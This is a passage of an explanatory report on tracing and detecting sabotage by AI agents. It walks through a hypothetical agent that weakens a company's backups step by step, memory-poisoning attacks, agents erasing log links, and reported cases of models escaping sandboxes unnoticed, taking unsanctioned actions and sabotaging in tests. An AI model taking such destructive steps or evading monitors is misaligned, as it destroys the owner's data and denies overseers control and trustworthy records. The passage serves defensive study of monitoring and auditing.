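The three events in the backup case all start at the agent and end at the retention setting, the notice rule, and the old archive, respectively. No event starts where an earlier one ended, so no pair meets the condition. If the agent read the retention setting again before redirecting the notices, that read would link the first two events, but it would also link the setting to everything the agent did afterwards.

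Software could instead link the three changes because the same agent made them, but that link would not single them out. If the agent made 3,000 changes that month, the same link would hold for about 4.5 billion sets of three.

Linking changes by the asset they affect is more selective. If 40 of the 3,000 changes affected the customer database or its backups, only 9,880 groups of three remain, and an analyst could read all 40 changes. This method also picks up changes to the same asset by other accounts, so it would still work if one copy of the agent shortened the retention period and another redirected the notices.

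It is hard to tell what affects what. The retention setting belongs to the backup service and the archive sits in a backup folder, but the notice rule may belong to the mail system and contain no reference to the database. Software would connect it only if the company had a map showing that recovery depends on someone reading those notices. A map that is too broad would not help either, because if it treats all the servers as one asset, an agent that maintains servers affects that asset all day. The agent also should not be responsible for updating the map.

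*AGATE* (2026) describes a related defense for agents that uses a ledger of effects to connect successive operations. In its tests, legitimate reuse of content caused problems for checks that compare content. Linking by asset avoids this problem because it does not depend on matching text, but it can still join unrelated changes.

### A rule that must stay true

A more direct method is to check the property that the company cares about, which in this case is that it can restore its data even if backups stop working for a while. Programmers use the term "invariant" for a property that must always hold.

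Suppose the backup service originally keeps copies for 60 days and deletes them by age, even when new backups fail. Failure notices reach the staff within a day. Without notices, the staff would discover a failure at their monthly inspection, up to 30 days later. The agent shortens the retention period to 7 days, redirects the notices and deletes the old archive. If backups then start to fail on day 0, the outcome depends on which changes the agent has made:

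| Changes made | Staff discover the failure by | Last regular copy expires | Left to restore at discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 1 | Day 60 | Recent copies and the archive |
| Shorter retention | Day 1 | Day 7 | Recent copies and the archive |
| Redirected notices | Day 30 | Day 60 | Regular copies and the archive |
| Deleted archive | Day 1 | Day 60 | Recent copies |
| Shorter retention and redirected notices | Day 30 | Day 7 | The old archive only |
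| All three | Day 30 | Day 7 | Nothing |

None of the changes does much harm alone. The first two together leave the company with an archive that may be badly out of date, and the third removes that archive.

If D is the longest time a failure can go unnoticed and R is the retention period, the company could require that

D < R, or an older archive exists

Originally D is 1 and R is 60. After all three changes, D is 30, R is 7, and no archive exists, so the rule fails. Whatever the order of the changes, the rule fails only at the last one, which software could block by testing each change before applying it. A company that did not want to rely on an old archive could require D < R on its own, and the software would then raise the alarm as soon as the agent had changed both D and R.

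The rule also gives an analyst a starting point. Only a few records determine D, R and whether the archive exists, so the analyst can look up who last changed each record instead of searching 4.5 billion combinations.

Cuppens and Miège's preconditions could express the same case by specifying a harmful final step, but the company would have to foresee that step. Listing what a company needs is usually easier than listing every way of taking it away. But some needs, such as "the company's research is heading in a useful direction", are hard to write as a test.

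A rule is also unreliable if the values it uses are wrong. If the notice rule points to an inbox that nobody reads, software that checks only the settings will calculate the wrong D. The staff can measure D by making a harmless test job fail and timing how long someone takes to respond. They can also restore a copy onto a spare machine, which tests the backup as well as its settings. A monthly restore could leave the company exposed for a month, so it works best alongside an automatic check of every change. Someone other than the agent should run both the restores and the checks.

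### Links outside the log

In the leak case, the analyst can trace the path from the table to the address only if every step appears in a log they can access and match to the others. If each link has an independent 90% chance of surviving, a chain of five links survives intact 59% of the time and a chain of ten 35% of the time.

Links between an agent's sessions are easy to lose. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examines attacks that plant material in an agent's memory, which the agent later retrieves. A basic log of tool calls records the retrievals, the actions and their times, but not which retrieval an action used. In 12 of 40 successful attacks, the agent had also retrieved harmless decoy facts before it sent anything, so the log alone could not show which retrieval carried the planted material. Logging the contents and arguments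 of the calls would help.

The causal trail also breaks when an attack moves between machines. Wang and colleagues argue that auditing one host at a time cannot fully reconstruct an attack that spans several, and propose building the graph across the network. Teams of agents need more records, because they delegate work and act at the same time. *Causality Laundering* (2026) suggests delegation tokens, which record what one agent has allowed another to do and whose permissions can only narrow each time work is delegated, and vector clocks, which establish the order of events without relying on the machines' own clocks.

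With a vector clock, each agent keeps a list of how many events it knows of from each agent, and attaches the list to its messages. Suppose agent A's list is (3, 0) when it sends agent B a file, and B's list becomes (3, 1) when the file arrives. No number in the first list is larger than its counterpart in the second, and at least one is smaller, so A's action could have influenced B's. If two events have the lists (4, 0) and (3, 1), each list is larger in one position, so neither event could have influenced the other through the logged messages.

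Outside services and people are harder to include in a provenance graph. In the July incident during AISI's testing, the malicious code could have reached the project's users only if the maintainer, who was outside the test, had accepted it. AISI's own logs could contain the submission, but the maintainer's decision and anything that followed on users' computers would have been recorded elsewhere, if at all.

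Something similar could happen inside a company if the agent in the backup case recommends redirecting the failure notices and an administrator agrees and makes the change. The log would list the change under the administrator's name, and a backward trace would end there. The company could require change requests to name any agent whose advice prompted them, which would restore the link when people remember to fill it in. Advice passed on in conversation would still leave no record. Checking the rule D < R doesn't require this link, because the rule fails no matter who redirects the notices, but finding the agent's part would still require asking the administrator.

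A link may also be missing because the agent removed it. For this reason, Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* for treating recording systems as security-critical.

### Carelessness or intent

Even a complete graph shows only what could have influenced what. An agent that shortens the retention period because it misunderstands the company's needs leaves the same edges as one that wants the company to lose its data. In the memory study, harmless actions based on stored facts had the same structure as attacks. Shenoy and colleagues make a similar point about research, where mistakes are common and finding a flaw does not show that anyone put it there deliberately.

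A provenance graph doesn't contain the agent's written reasoning, which sometimes helps explain a change. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that monitors that see only actions are also becoming less effective. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Detectors have also performed worse in tests against adaptive attackers. One monitor's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 23% in an AISI evaluation described in Faisal's *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (2026).

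Repetition is one source of evidence about intent. Suppose an agent makes eight mistaken changes to backup settings in a year, and all eight make recovery harder. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or harm recovery, the chance of all eight harming it would be 1 in 256. But an agent told to save money will tend to keep too little backup data. If 80% of its honest mistakes made recovery harder, the chance would be 0.8^8, or about 17%. Assuming a saboteur's changes would all do harm, the eight mistakes provide 5.5 nats of evidence for sabotage in the first case and only 1.8 in the second. An operator could estimate the percentage of honest mistakes that harm recovery by giving the same tasks to other models or to people.

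Repeated misbehavior can also come from a misunderstanding shared across runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of the AISI test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is too often for a one-off accident, but the model could have falsely believed in every run that the targets were simulated. *Gram* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 simulated situations designed to tempt them into sabotage. Many of these cases were explained by overeagerness, where the model role-played too much or pursued its goal too determinedly.

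Replays can separate some of these explanations. The operator restores the state of the system just before the suspicious step and runs the agent many times, then changes one fact and runs it again. For the backup case, three changes would be informative:

- The instructions state that the company needs 60 days of backups. An agent that had misread the policy should now leave the retention period alone.
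- The agent can save the same amount by moving copies to cheaper storage. An agent that cared only about cost would have less reason to delete anything.
- The task is to make recovery more reliable, whatever it costs. An agent that still weakened the backups would need some other explanation.

Suppose the agent shortens the retention period in 60 of 100 ordinary replays but in only 5 of 100 when cheaper storage is available. Storage cost then explains most of the behavior. If the number stays near 60 with cheaper storage, cost is a poor explanation, but the agent might still have a habit of tidying up old files. An investigator becomes more confident of sabotage only as such tests rule out the plausible innocent explanations.

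Asking the model what it would do is no substitute for a replay. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often attacked even where, asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and they recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

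Rare behavior takes many replays to reproduce. If an agent weakens the backups in 1% of runs, an operator needs about 300 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and many more to measure whether changing a fact affects the behavior. The operator also needs the same version of the model and an accurate copy of everything the agent could see, including any notes it had saved.

Investigators can also look for intent by examining the model apart from the incident. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage Anthropic itself, along with two harmless models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the harmless ones. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal their aims, so the result is weak evidence that the same audit would expose an agent that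 hid them.
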